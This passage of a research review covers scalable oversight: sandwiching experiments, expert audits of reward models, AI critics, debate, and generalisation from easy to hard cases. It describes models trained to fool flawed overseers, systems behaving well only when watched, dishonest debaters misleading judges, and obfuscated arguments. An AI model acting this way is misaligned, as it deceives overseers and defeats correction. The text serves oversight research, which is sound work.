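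The researchers compared ways of helping this overseer. If the player has to list the words it is aiming for, the overseer no longer needs to go through all the good words, so its laziness stops mattering. If a second model points out bad words that the guesser might choose first, the overseer no longer needs to search for them, so ignoring some does no harm. Neither method corrects misjudged similarity, because the overseer still makes the final comparison itself. The researchers acknowledge that these results follow from how they wrote the program, but the results still distinguish failures to look, which assistance can fix, from failures of judgement, which may remain.

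The study also tested what happens when the player has a reason to fool the overseer. Write R_o for the reward that the overseer gives and R_r for the reward that a flawless overseer would give. The player was trained on

$$R = R_o + \alpha(R_o - R_r)$$

where α sets how much extra it earns for outputs that the flawed overseer scores too high. When the overseer worked without help and ignored one of the four bad words, setting α to 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 words but the overseer's own score by only about 0.05. When the player had to list its targets, fooling the overseer took a worse flaw and an α of 0.75, and the true score fell by only about 0.3.

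A method that works under this treatment has passed a harder test than one that works with a cooperative model. But the formula requires R_r, so researchers can use it only where they already have a flawless overseer. They also chose the flaws themselves, and nobody has a complete list of the flaws in human judgement.

### From sandwiched tasks to tasks above every expert

Cotra hoped that techniques developed this way would also work on models that outperform every expert. She reasoned that if similar tools helped people at several levels of ability match the judgement of more capable people, in several subjects and without using the experts' knowledge, there would be no particular reason for those tools to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better.

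Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of the essay and thought this inference needed much more care. A technique might work only while the AI system can't model human psychology in detail, or only while developers optimise its outputs weakly. It might also work only if the test cases resemble those in actual use, and a very capable system could change the latter through its effect on the world. Yudkowsky still saw some use in the experiments, but he wanted researchers to state which conditions held in an experiment and might be necessary for its success.

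Existing evidence gives some support to the point about optimisation. In the 2022 experiment, nobody trained the assistant to win the participants' approval. Wen and colleagues did train models on imperfect rewards, and people then accepted more of the models' wrong answers (though flaws in the set-up of the passage experiment limit what it shows). A technique that gives good labels for a fixed model may therefore give worse ones once developers train a reward model on those labels and optimise against it. A sandwiching experiment could test this only if it included that training and had experts judge the trained model's outputs.

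A harder problem is a system that behaves well when experts could catch it and badly when they couldn't. Such a system would pass every sandwiching experiment, because experts can check the answers in all of them. Cotra accepted that her proposed projects were not designed to expose such systems. She expected milder forms of this behaviour to appear first, in models too weak to do catastrophic harm, and thought that researchers working with large models would have a decent chance of learning from them. Success on sandwiched tasks doesn't support these predictions.

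Evan Hubinger, then also at MIRI, worried instead that getting a model to give good medical advice would take a lot of medicine-specific engineering, which would teach researchers little about other subjects. He preferred to work directly on getting models to answer honestly. Cotra replied that this goal would lead researchers towards errors that people can already spot, and that it left out tasks such as helping non-programmers to supervise a coding model. Hubinger found the point about errors persuasive, but still expected much of the effort to go into product engineering. His worry applies to the extrapolation too, since if a method works because of some peculiarity of medicine, its success there is no reason to trust it in mathematics.

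Cotra's argument is strongest if the same technique works at several levels, for instance by helping beginners match students, students match graduates and graduates match leading specialists, because one more step would then continue an established pattern. The human experiments described here didn't test this. Bowman and colleagues compared one group with one estimate of expert performance on each task. In the later studies, people assisted by an AI system did no better than the system alone.

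For models more capable than any expert, Cotra suggested giving specialists and ordinary people the same AI assistance, then comparing models trained on each group's feedback. If the assistance works as intended, the models should behave alike, so a difference would reveal a problem. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because both groups might have accepted the same mistakes from the assistant.

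### When the experts stop being better than the model

Sandwiching also requires people who are more capable than the model, and they are becoming harder to find. GPQA, published by David Rein and colleagues in 2023, looked well suited to such experiments. Specialists wrote its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that skilled people from other fields would usually fail, even with web access. Leading AI models have since outscored specialists on the Diamond subset, which contains the benchmark's best-validated questions.

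The answer key still works, because the specialists settled the answers when they wrote the questions. But if a model gets 95% of the questions right, a novice who copied it every time would also score 95%. Copying and good judgement would lead to different answers on only about five of every 100 questions, and some of those five might be mistakes in the key. Longer answers in these subjects have no key, and specialists are no longer the obvious people to judge them when they come from such a model.

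Researchers can restore the upper layer by using an older or weaker model, but the result then applies to that model. They can also give the experts more information or time than the non-experts. The non-experts might see only the abstract of a scientific paper while the model and the experts read all of it, or they might get ten minutes while the experts get a week. These methods can't reproduce the case in which nobody yet knows what to ask about a new design, because researchers would have to know the question before they could withhold it.

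## How can held-out experts audit a reward model trained on non-expert labels?

Held-out experts, who are used in sandwiching experiments to test ways of helping non-experts, can also test a finished reward model. Developers train the model only on non-expert labels, and experts who took no part in the training then judge the outputs it scores. The aim is to find out whether the model reproduces its raters' mistakes or judges outputs more accurately than they do. It could be more accurate because a reward model is usually a language model with some extra training, and may have been trained on more text about the subject than any of its raters has read.

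### Running the audit

Experts count as held out only if they did not label the training data, write the rating instructions, or help choose which version of the reward model to keep. In *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, six medical experts scored 500 questions about cancer care, and the researchers trained a reward model on those scores and used it to score another 15,500. This saved a lot of expert time, but anyone auditing that reward model would need different experts.

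Next, the auditors collect outputs produced under several strengths of optimisation, such as the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64, or successive stages of reinforcement learning. A random sample shows how the reward model does on typical answers, but developers will use the model to pick unusual ones. In the earlier best-of-n example, convincing mistakes made up 5% of random answers but 96% of the answers the reward model scored highest out of 64. The auditors should also include some answers written by experts, to test whether the reward model gives higher scores to work that is better than the language model's own.

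The experts then judge pairs of outputs without knowing each output's source, its reward model score or anyone else's judgment. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) show how to do this for translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They removed the names of the ten sources, some of which were human translators. The raters were professional translators, and each saw the documents in a different random order. They could read the whole document around each sentence, and had to mark every error (up to five per sentence) and say how serious it was. A separate group of professionals gave only a score from 0 to 6. Both groups ranked the human translations first, but the lead was much clearer in the group that marked errors.

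Finally, a new group of non-experts judges the same pairs under the original raters' conditions. Each pair now has three verdicts, from the experts, the non-experts and the reward model.

### What to report

Two very different reward models can have the same rate of agreement with the experts, which is the obvious measure to use. Suppose the experts and non-experts agree on 320 of 400 pairs and differ on the other 80.

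| Verdicts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 304 | 264 |
| Reward model differs from both groups | 16 | 56 |
| Reward model sides with non-experts against experts | 72 | 32 |
| Reward model sides with experts against non-experts | 8 | 48 |
| **Agreement with experts, all pairs** | **78%** | **78%** |
| **Agreement with experts, disputed pairs** | **10%** | **60%** |

Model A is close to a reward model that simply imitates its raters, which would score 0% on the disputed pairs. Model B makes more mistakes of its own but is often right when its raters are wrong. The usual test would favour A, because A agrees with the non-experts on 94% of pairs and B does so on only 74%. The same problem arose in the example with 1,000 pairs, but here the experts' verdicts make it possible to detect.

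The audit should also report the false positive rate, the share of expert-rejected outputs that the reward model accepts. A reward model gives scores, so auditors have to choose a cutoff for acceptance. They could set it so that, before optimisation, the reward model accepts the same share of outputs as the experts do. They should then keep it fixed, because a cutoff that rises with the scores during training can hide an increase in the false positive rate.

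This rate matters because non-experts tend to err by accepting too much. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a comparison of crowd workers and professional translators across 11 languages, in which the crowd workers consistently rated machine translations higher than the professionals did and corrected very little. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably inherit their leniency.

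Auditors need to repeat both measures at each strength of optimisation, alongside the reward model's average score and the share of outputs the experts approve. If the scores keep rising after expert approval starts to fall, developers know roughly where to stop optimising.

### How many pairs are enough?

An agreement rate from a sample has a margin of error. If p is the observed rate and n the number of pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

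$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 78% on 400 pairs, this gives a margin of 4.1 points, or a range of about 74 to 82%. The more useful figure, Model B's 60%, comes from only 80 disputed pairs, so its margin is 10.7 points and the true rate could be from about 49 to 71%. That range is far above the 0% of a pure imitator, but it includes 50%, so it doesn't quite establish that B is better than a coin toss when experts and non-experts differ.

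Reducing the margin of error on disputed pairs to four percentage points takes about 600 disputed pairs. If a fifth of all pairs are disputed, experts would have to judge 3,000 pairs to find that many. The true margins are also wider if many pairs come from the same few requests, because one error in interpreting a request may make the reward model rank every pair from that request wrongly.

Auditors can save some of this effort, because they can see where the reward model and the non-experts differ before they involve any expert. With only two options, the experts must side with one or the other on those pairs. For model B there are 104 such pairs, and the experts could judge all of them. They would then need only a random sample of the other 296, to estimate how often the reward model and the non-experts are wrong together. (The auditors must weight the two groups by their true sizes when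 they combine the results.)

### The closest case: choosing translations

The closest published case is from machine translation, where researchers call a model that scores translations a metric. Gehrmann argues that metrics and reward models do much the same job, since both give generated text a score meant to match human judgement. The metric BLEURT compares a translation with a human reference translation. Its developers trained it on ratings from WMT, a yearly translation competition that uses crowd workers and researchers as raters because professionals cost too much.

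In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used BLEURT to choose among 1,000 machine translations of each sentence. Since a real user has no reference translation, they scored each candidate against all the others and kept the one with the highest average. Professional translators then marked the errors, with five points for a major error and one for most minor ones.

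| English to German | BLEURT score | Error points from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine translation | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| Translations chosen with BLEURT | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 75.6 | 0.39 |

BLEURT correctly scored the human translation above the ordinary machine translation. But it scored the translations chosen with its help higher still, even though the experts gave them more than four times as many error points as the human one. Optimisation improved the translations, but it also raised BLEURT's scores so far that they no longer measured how good the translations were. An earlier version of BLEURT also ranked the chosen translations above the human one, contrary to the experts. From German to English, the experts agreed with BLEURT's ranking and gave the chosen translations fewer error points than the human one (0.27 against 0.45).

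This isn't a full audit. Non-experts didn't rate the same translations, so there are no disputed pairs to examine, and the main comparison used only one strength of selection. WMT's raters also weren't all non-experts. In 2020, at least, those who judged translations into German included some translators.

Freitag and colleagues compared WMT's crowd workers with professionals as raters of translations. For Chinese to English, the two groups' rankings of systems correlated negatively. For English to German, WMT's raters ranked a human translation that was deliberately reworded as freely as possible last of ten, while the professionals ranked it third, behind only the two other human translations. Most automatic metrics came closer to the professionals' ranking than WMT's raters did, so a scoring model can do better than non-experts.

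The metrics were less successful when human translations were ranked alongside machine ones. Among machine translations into German, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the professionals' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Adding human translations lowered the correlation to 0.12. The metrics could order outputs of familiar quality but often failed to rank better ones higher, and a reward model that has to score work beyond its raters' level may have the same problem.

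### Judge models against specialists

None of the studies in this section audits a reward model trained on non-expert labels, though some show how such an audit could work. Most studies that bring in specialists test judge models, which are general language models that researchers instruct to evaluate outputs without training them on non-expert labels for the task.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) came closest to such an audit because it included non-experts. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared two AI answers to each of 25 questions in their field. Ten lay users per field and GPT-4 made the same comparisons.

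| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |

The study doesn't report what GPT-4 did when the lay users and experts disagreed, but these figures limit how often it could have sided with the experts. For a randomly chosen dietetics question, lay user and dietitian, GPT-4 differs from the lay user 20% of the time and from the dietitian 36% of the time. Whenever the two people disagree, GPT-4 must differ from exactly one of them, so it can have sided with the dietitian in at most 20/(20 + 36), or 36%, of disputed cases. For the psychologists, the limit is 33%.

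The experts' explanations suggest why. They objected to false or harmful statements that GPT-4 overlooked, such as an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detail as greater clarity, while the psychologists worried that too much detail could alarm a patient. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 leans towards lay preferences because developers usually collect training feedback from lay users. If so, the study indirectly audits that feedback, but it can't separate the feedback's effect from that of the rest of GPT-4's training. The 64% also has a margin of error of about 19 points, because each field had 25 questions.

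In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), Yu, Fisher and colleagues trained language models to write weather reports, with part of the reward coming from a judge model that checked individual claims against official forecasts. To audit the judge, three meteorologists labelled 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral, without knowing which reports were human-written. The judge agreed with the individual meteorologists on 37%, 63% and 57% of claims, and the meteorologists agreed with one another on only 46 to 57%.

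The judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But the experts didn't agree with one another much, so a judge could match that level of agreement while making quite different mistakes. The 100 claims also came from just five forecasting tasks, and the audit didn't cover the other part of the reward, a score for the report as a whole.

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, paid specialists $250 an hour to check AI answers about images, with three people on each item. They used specialists only for longer answers and took existing answer keys for the rest. The best judge models, all from 2024, preferred the right answer in 72% of pairs. The most useful finding may be that, on questions about academic subjects and mathematics, the specialists rejected about 40% of the answers that had reached the right result, because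 the reasoning was flawed. A reward model that agreed with the answer key on all of those answers would still be approving flawed reasoning.

Experts agree much more when they answer narrower questions. For *ProfBench* (2025), Wang, Jung and colleagues recruited 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, who wrote 15 to 60 criteria for each task and marked whether AI reports met them. Two more specialists re-marked 1,127 of these items, and agreement reached a kappa of 0.912. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1.) The best judge model scored 78.2%, which is its macro-F1 (a measure that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria) minus a penalty for treating some AI systems' reports more leniently than others. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, also uses macro-F1 to compare a judge model with physicians. For *DRBench Pro*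 (2026), ten annotators with PhD-level training reached a kappa of 0.841 on 3,695 similar items.

This agreement is limited to the written criteria. One criterion in the finance tasks requires the report to say that breaking a certain liquidity policy could harm a fund's credit rating. Only an expert would know that this belongs in the report, but almost anyone can check whether it is there. *DRBench Pro* even told its annotators not to fill gaps from their own knowledge. A reward model could therefore do well on every item and still miss a fatal flaw that no criterion covers.

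### Disagreement sets a ceiling

When experts make mistakes, even a perfect reward model will sometimes disagree with them, most often on pairs where they and the non-experts disagree. Suppose non-experts pick the better answer in 80% of 400 pairs and an expert does so in 85%. The 85% figure is roughly what the dietitians' 75% agreement implies, if each question had a right answer and their mistakes were independent. The expert and non-experts would then disagree on 116 pairs, and the expert would be right on only 68 of them. A perfect reward model would therefore agree with the expert on just 59% of the disputed pairs.

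Taking the majority vote of three such experts raises their accuracy to 94% and the ceiling to about 79%. An audit should use panels where it can, and report how often each expert agrees with the others on the same disputed pairs. A reward model's score of 60% would be poor if individual experts score 90%, but excellent if they also score 60%.

Better instructions also help specialists agree. Yasunaga and colleagues raised the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75% by telling the specialists to concentrate on major errors and omissions. They also dropped comparisons where all three specialists gave different answers or most saw a tie. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the cases closest to the limit of the experts' own competence.

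Some disagreement remains even with careful procedures. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement scores of about 0.58 for professional translators working from English to German and 0.41 from Chinese to English, although they marked individual errors under detailed rules. Experts may also disagree without either being wrong, as when two psychologists differ over how much warmth a reply needs, and a larger panel won't resolve that kind of disagreement.

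### Time, persuasion and prior knowledge

One round of an expert audit would cost $150,000 if three experts, paid $250 an hour, each spent half an hour on each of 400 pairs. Subjects where quality varies more need larger samples. Freitag and colleagues estimated that ranking translation systems reliably takes about 950 professional ratings per system for English to German, but about 3,700 for Chinese to English. Developers will be tempted to reuse the same experts and outputs after each change to the reward model, but each reuse lets the experts' views shape the model, until the experts are no longer held out.

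Optimised outputs may fool experts too, as they fooled the students and hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' study. To measure this, auditors can have another specialist insert realistic mistakes into correct outputs that match the style of the optimised ones, then mix them in with the other outputs the experts review. If the experts miss a quarter of the planted errors, their approval of the other outputs deserves less trust. This method tests only for the kinds of mistake that the other specialist can think of.

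No reward model built on a modern language model learns from non-experts alone. The underlying model was probably trained on textbooks, professional guidelines and expert reviews, and possibly on the test questions and their answers. Auditors can avoid leaked test questions by writing new ones or keeping some secret, as Wang and colleagues do with half of theirs. General expert knowledge is harder to remove, and developers wouldn't want to remove it, but it limits what a good result shows. A reward model may agree with doctors over lay raters because it was trained on what doctors write, which wouldn't help it judge a discovery that nobody has written about. Auditors can get some idea of this effect by testing the same language model as a judge before it is trained on any non-expert labels. If it already agrees with the experts on 55% of disputed pairs and the finished reward model does so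 on 60%, most of that ability didn't come from the non-expert labels.

When outputs are beyond every expert's competence, the audit has the same problem it was meant to solve. A reward model that is right where the experts are wrong is marked wrong, just as the always-right model was when raters supplied the labels. Auditors could send the pairs on which the reward model and the experts disagree back to the experts for a second look, mixed with other pairs so that the experts don't know which verdicts are in doubt. If the experts change their minds far more often on the disputed pairs, the reward model may be responding to something they missed. If they stand by their verdicts, they may be right, or they may be unable to find the flaw however long they look.

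## Does AI assistance let evaluators judge harder outputs?

A specialist who can't find the flaw in a proof may still recognise it once someone points to the line. If an AI system can point out such flaws, auditors can test a reward model on outputs that unaided people would misjudge. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment did better when they could question an assistant, though copying its answers could explain much of the gain. Other researchers have studied more structured help, either from a critic that lists flaws in an output or from a debate in which two models argue for opposite verdicts.

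### What a critic changes

A reviewer who approves a 3,000-line program is claiming that no input breaks it. A critic can instead give the reviewer a much smaller claim to check, such as "line 412 crashes if the list is empty". The reviewer can test this by running the program on an empty list, without having to trust the critic.

A critic's result is harder to interpret when it finds no problems. Suppose 30% of programs contain a serious bug, and the critic never raises a false alarm. If it catches 80% of the bugs, a program it passes still has an 8% chance of containing one. If it catches only 30%, the chance is 23%. So how much evaluators can trust an approval depends on the critic's catch rate, which researchers can measure only on known bugs.

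In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked people to list every flaw they could find in a short summary of one aspect of a longer text. Half of them also saw eight critiques written by a language model. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing their best, or from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

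On the model's own summaries, unaided reviewers found something to criticise 54% of the time and assisted reviewers 78%. The increase could just mean that reviewers had accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to check the results. They found that assisted reviewers had caught the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% without help, and judged about the same share of criticisms valid (71% against 73%). Assistance therefore helped reviewers find real flaws, though they still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

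The researchers first tried having people compare answers, which is how most reward models learn, but found that harder to work with and switched to finding flaws. This matters for testing reward models because a list of flaws doesn't settle which of two answers is better, especially if the critic reports three small faults in one and misses a serious fault in the other.

They also compared the model's ability to tell that an answer was flawed with its ability to explain the flaw. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them. A reward model only has to tell good answers from bad. It could therefore correctly give a low score to an answer whose flaw no critic can explain, and an assisted evaluator would then mark the reward model as mistaken.

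### A critic for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so there was a known flaw to find. The researchers also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

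Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of cases when the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes. But human raters had already noticed every bug in that set, so at least one person was able to find each of them. The deliberately inserted bugs were harder, but less like the mistakes models naturally make.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. Contractors who worked from its reviews deleted some of these false reports, so they made fewer than the critic alone while catching about as many real bugs. They did better than people working alone, but they filtered the critic's findings more than they added to them.

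The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so 6% of the time. Part of that difference probably arises because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and no one checked the lower ratings against known answers. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones.

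### Two models before a judge

A critic can mislead a reviewer who cannot check its claims. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, gives a second model a reason to expose the first model's misleading claims. Two equally capable models defend different answers and reply to each other's arguments. A less capable judge then picks an answer, and the model that defended it wins. If refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, the best way to win is to argue honestly for the true answer.

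Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, and hard questions about short stories from QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations that the software certified as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges.

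| Judges | Debaters or advisers | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| People | GPT-4 | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate didn't help in the second row because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), so they hardly needed an opponent to expose it. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time. In just over half of all mistakes in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

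Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of optimisation, under which reward models tend to fail. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive advisers made judges less accurate in consultancy, whereas more persuasive debaters made them more accurate in debate, because the side with the right answer gained more. However, choosing among 16 arguments is mild optimisation compared with training, and the models had already received training that favoured honesty.

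Human judges' confidence also helped predict their accuracy. When the researchers dropped every debate verdict given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. Auditors who discarded a third of their pairs this way would get much more accurate labels, but they would lose mostly the hard cases they set out to test.

### When debate doesn't help

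In all of these debates, the judge lacked only the text, and verified quotations could supply the relevant passages. Khan and colleagues point out that without these quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would never know. Quotations wouldn't help a rater who can't follow a proof even after reading every line of it.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker language models judge debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science, logic and images. On every set, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. When only the debaters could read the text a question was about, every judge except the weakest was also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. Giving judges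 the text improved their accuracy more than debate did.

On text-only questions where the judge and debaters had the same information, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge's own answer. These tasks are the most similar to rating a proof beyond the rater's ability. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. The researchers suspect that models have had much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, so training the judges might help.

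They also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use, since a model usually gives the answer it thinks best. In consultancy, judges were about as convinced by the adviser's wrong choices as by its right ones. A reward model trained on those verdicts would learn to approve the adviser's mistakes. When the adviser faced an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones.

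Debate also works only if the truth has an advantage, and that advantage may be small with the judges who most need help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this in one-to-one conversations with language models. True and false claims were equally persuasive to participants who had little confidence in their initial answer. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only to people who were already confident of the truth. These conversations had no opposing debater, so they don't refute debate, but they suggest that a debater arguing for the truth has little advantage when the judge is unsure.

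### Right verdict, wrong reason

A judge can reject a flawed proof because of a step that was fine. The debate experiments above would count that verdict as correct because they scored only which answer the judge picked, but the same judge might reject a sound proof next time. To check whether a judge found the real flaw, researchers need to know where it is. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides this information for long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked what was wrong with it. One set of coding examples contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify the error, so a judge who checks only the verdicts would approve all of them.

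The researchers score a model first on whether it calls a solution correct or flawed, and then on whether it finds the same error as the expert. A language model decides whether the model's description of the error matches the expert's, which could introduce further errors. The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), reports that leading models already matched or beat conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets. Researchers can still use the datasets to study weaker judges, but they now contain little that is difficult for the strongest assistants.

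### Showing evidence without a verdict

Whether an AI assistant helps can depend on how it presents its work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on 60.5% and the human vote on 71.3%. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's rating for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

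The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. When raters saw its reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the verdict was right and significantly worse if it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When they saw only its search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. Combining these assisted votes with the AI's confident ratings gave 91.3% accuracy. Showing raters two opposed AI arguments, a kind of one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

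In a later round, the same pool of raters had improved with practice, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. An assistance method that helps in one test may therefore need retesting later with the same people.

Factual questions have a standard outside the rater. For questions of value, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in a post about this work that people remain the source of the standard, because an action that nobody would endorse even under the best conditions can't match human values. One reader replied that people's conclusions shift with how an argument is framed or what they happen to have read, so there may be no single correct answer. If so, when an assistant changes someone's verdict on a moral question, auditors can't easily tell whether it improved the person's judgment or only persuaded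 them.

### When the assistant has the same blind spots

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises a further objection. Developers train an assistant and the model it helps to judge on much the same text, so the two are often similar and may miss the same errors. Gehrmann's two reasoning models did this when they gave the same wrong verdicts on summaries far more often than chance would explain.

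A reward model looks more accurate than it is when the evaluators' AI assistant makes the same errors. Suppose the reward model prefers the worse answer in 100 of 1,000 pairs, and evaluators notice only the mistakes their assistant points out. If the assistant spots 80 of these mistakes, the measured accuracy is 92%, close to the true 90%. If the assistant is built on the same underlying model as the reward model and spots only 30, the measured accuracy is 97%.

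One reply is that a model can overlook a mistake while writing and still notice it while checking. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write and criticise summaries, and its critiques exposed flaws in its own work. Auditors can also pick an assistant from another developer, then use questions with known answers to count how often it and the reward model are wrong together. If that happens much more often than it would if their errors were independent, the assistant adds little. People help because their errors also differ from the AI's. In the fact-checking study, human accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

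### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a deeper weakness of debate, the problem of obfuscated arguments. One debater, A, splits a claim into parts to keep the judge's task small. The other, B, picks the false part, and they argue about that part alone. But A can split the claim so that exactly one part is false and neither debater can work out which.

Prime numbers provide an example. Finding the factors of a number with hundreds of digits can be infeasible, yet fast tests show whether it has any. Suppose A claims that such a number is prime, divides all the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The number is in fact the product of two large primes, so exactly one range does. B knows that A is wrong but can't say where, and a random pick will miss the false part 99.9% of the time. (A judge could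 run the fast test here, but most long arguments have no such shortcut.)

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a way round this. B gives a probability that each part is true, instead of having to find the false part. A can then win only by showing that one of these estimates is badly off. If B puts every range at 99.9%, A can't do that, because A doesn't know which range is false either.

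However, small doubts about individual steps can also undermine honest arguments. If a sound proof needs 1,000 steps and B gives each a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37% if the doubts are independent. The protocol therefore suits arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on every step being certain. Its guarantee also assumes idealised debaters, and trained models and human judges may not behave as the theorem requires.

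### How far can assistance stretch?

Assistance that works across a small gap in ability may fail across a large one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a contest and gives each side an Elo rating, the skill measure used in chess. The gap between the ratings predicts how often the overseer wins. The paper uses four games, including debate and finding deliberately hidden flaws in code, to estimate how these ratings change with a model's general ability.

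The same framework covers a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer, overseers have a 400-point advantage because checking is easier, and every step must succeed.

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
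| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are individually less likely to fail, but each added step is another chance for the chain to fail. The best chain in this example has four steps and still fails two-thirds of the time. The inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the advantage assumed for the overseer. Measuring that advantage requires games whose true winner is known.

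The same requirement limits the use of assisted verdicts as labels. By the earlier formula, if a reward model agrees with evaluators on 88% of pairs and they are right on 60%, as Khan's judges were without help, its true accuracy is between 48% and 72%. If they are right on 88%, as they were after a debate, it is between 76% and 100%. But the researchers know the judges' 88% accuracy only because QuALITY has an answer key. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that such methods are generally hard to verify because people struggle to evaluate the tasks that need them. For a proof that no specialist can settle, auditors would have to assume that assisted judges are still right 88% of the time, and they might not be able to tell from the judges' confidence if the real figure had dropped to 60%.

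## Does a reward model trained on easy cases stay right on hard ones?

Developers could instead train a reward model only on outputs that raters can judge reliably, then use it to score the rest. This works if the reward model has learned the standard the raters were applying, such as whether a proof is valid, and can apply it where the raters can't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the main reason for hope in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A language model that can write complicated code probably also has the information needed to tell whether the code does what the user asked. If so, its supervisor would only have to draw out that knowledge, rather than teach the model to judge code.

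A reward model trained on easy cases may fail on hard ones because labels on easy outputs fit more than one standard. Suppose raters mark thousands of school-level proofs without mistakes. Their labels fit both "valid" and "looks valid to a careful rater", since the two standards differ only on harder proofs. Which standard the reward model learns depends on inductive bias, the training method's tendency to favour some rules that fit the data over others.

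Researchers have studied two versions of the problem. In easy-to-hard generalisation, the labels are right but cover only easy cases. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the labels also cover hard cases, where many of them are wrong.

### Right labels, easy problems

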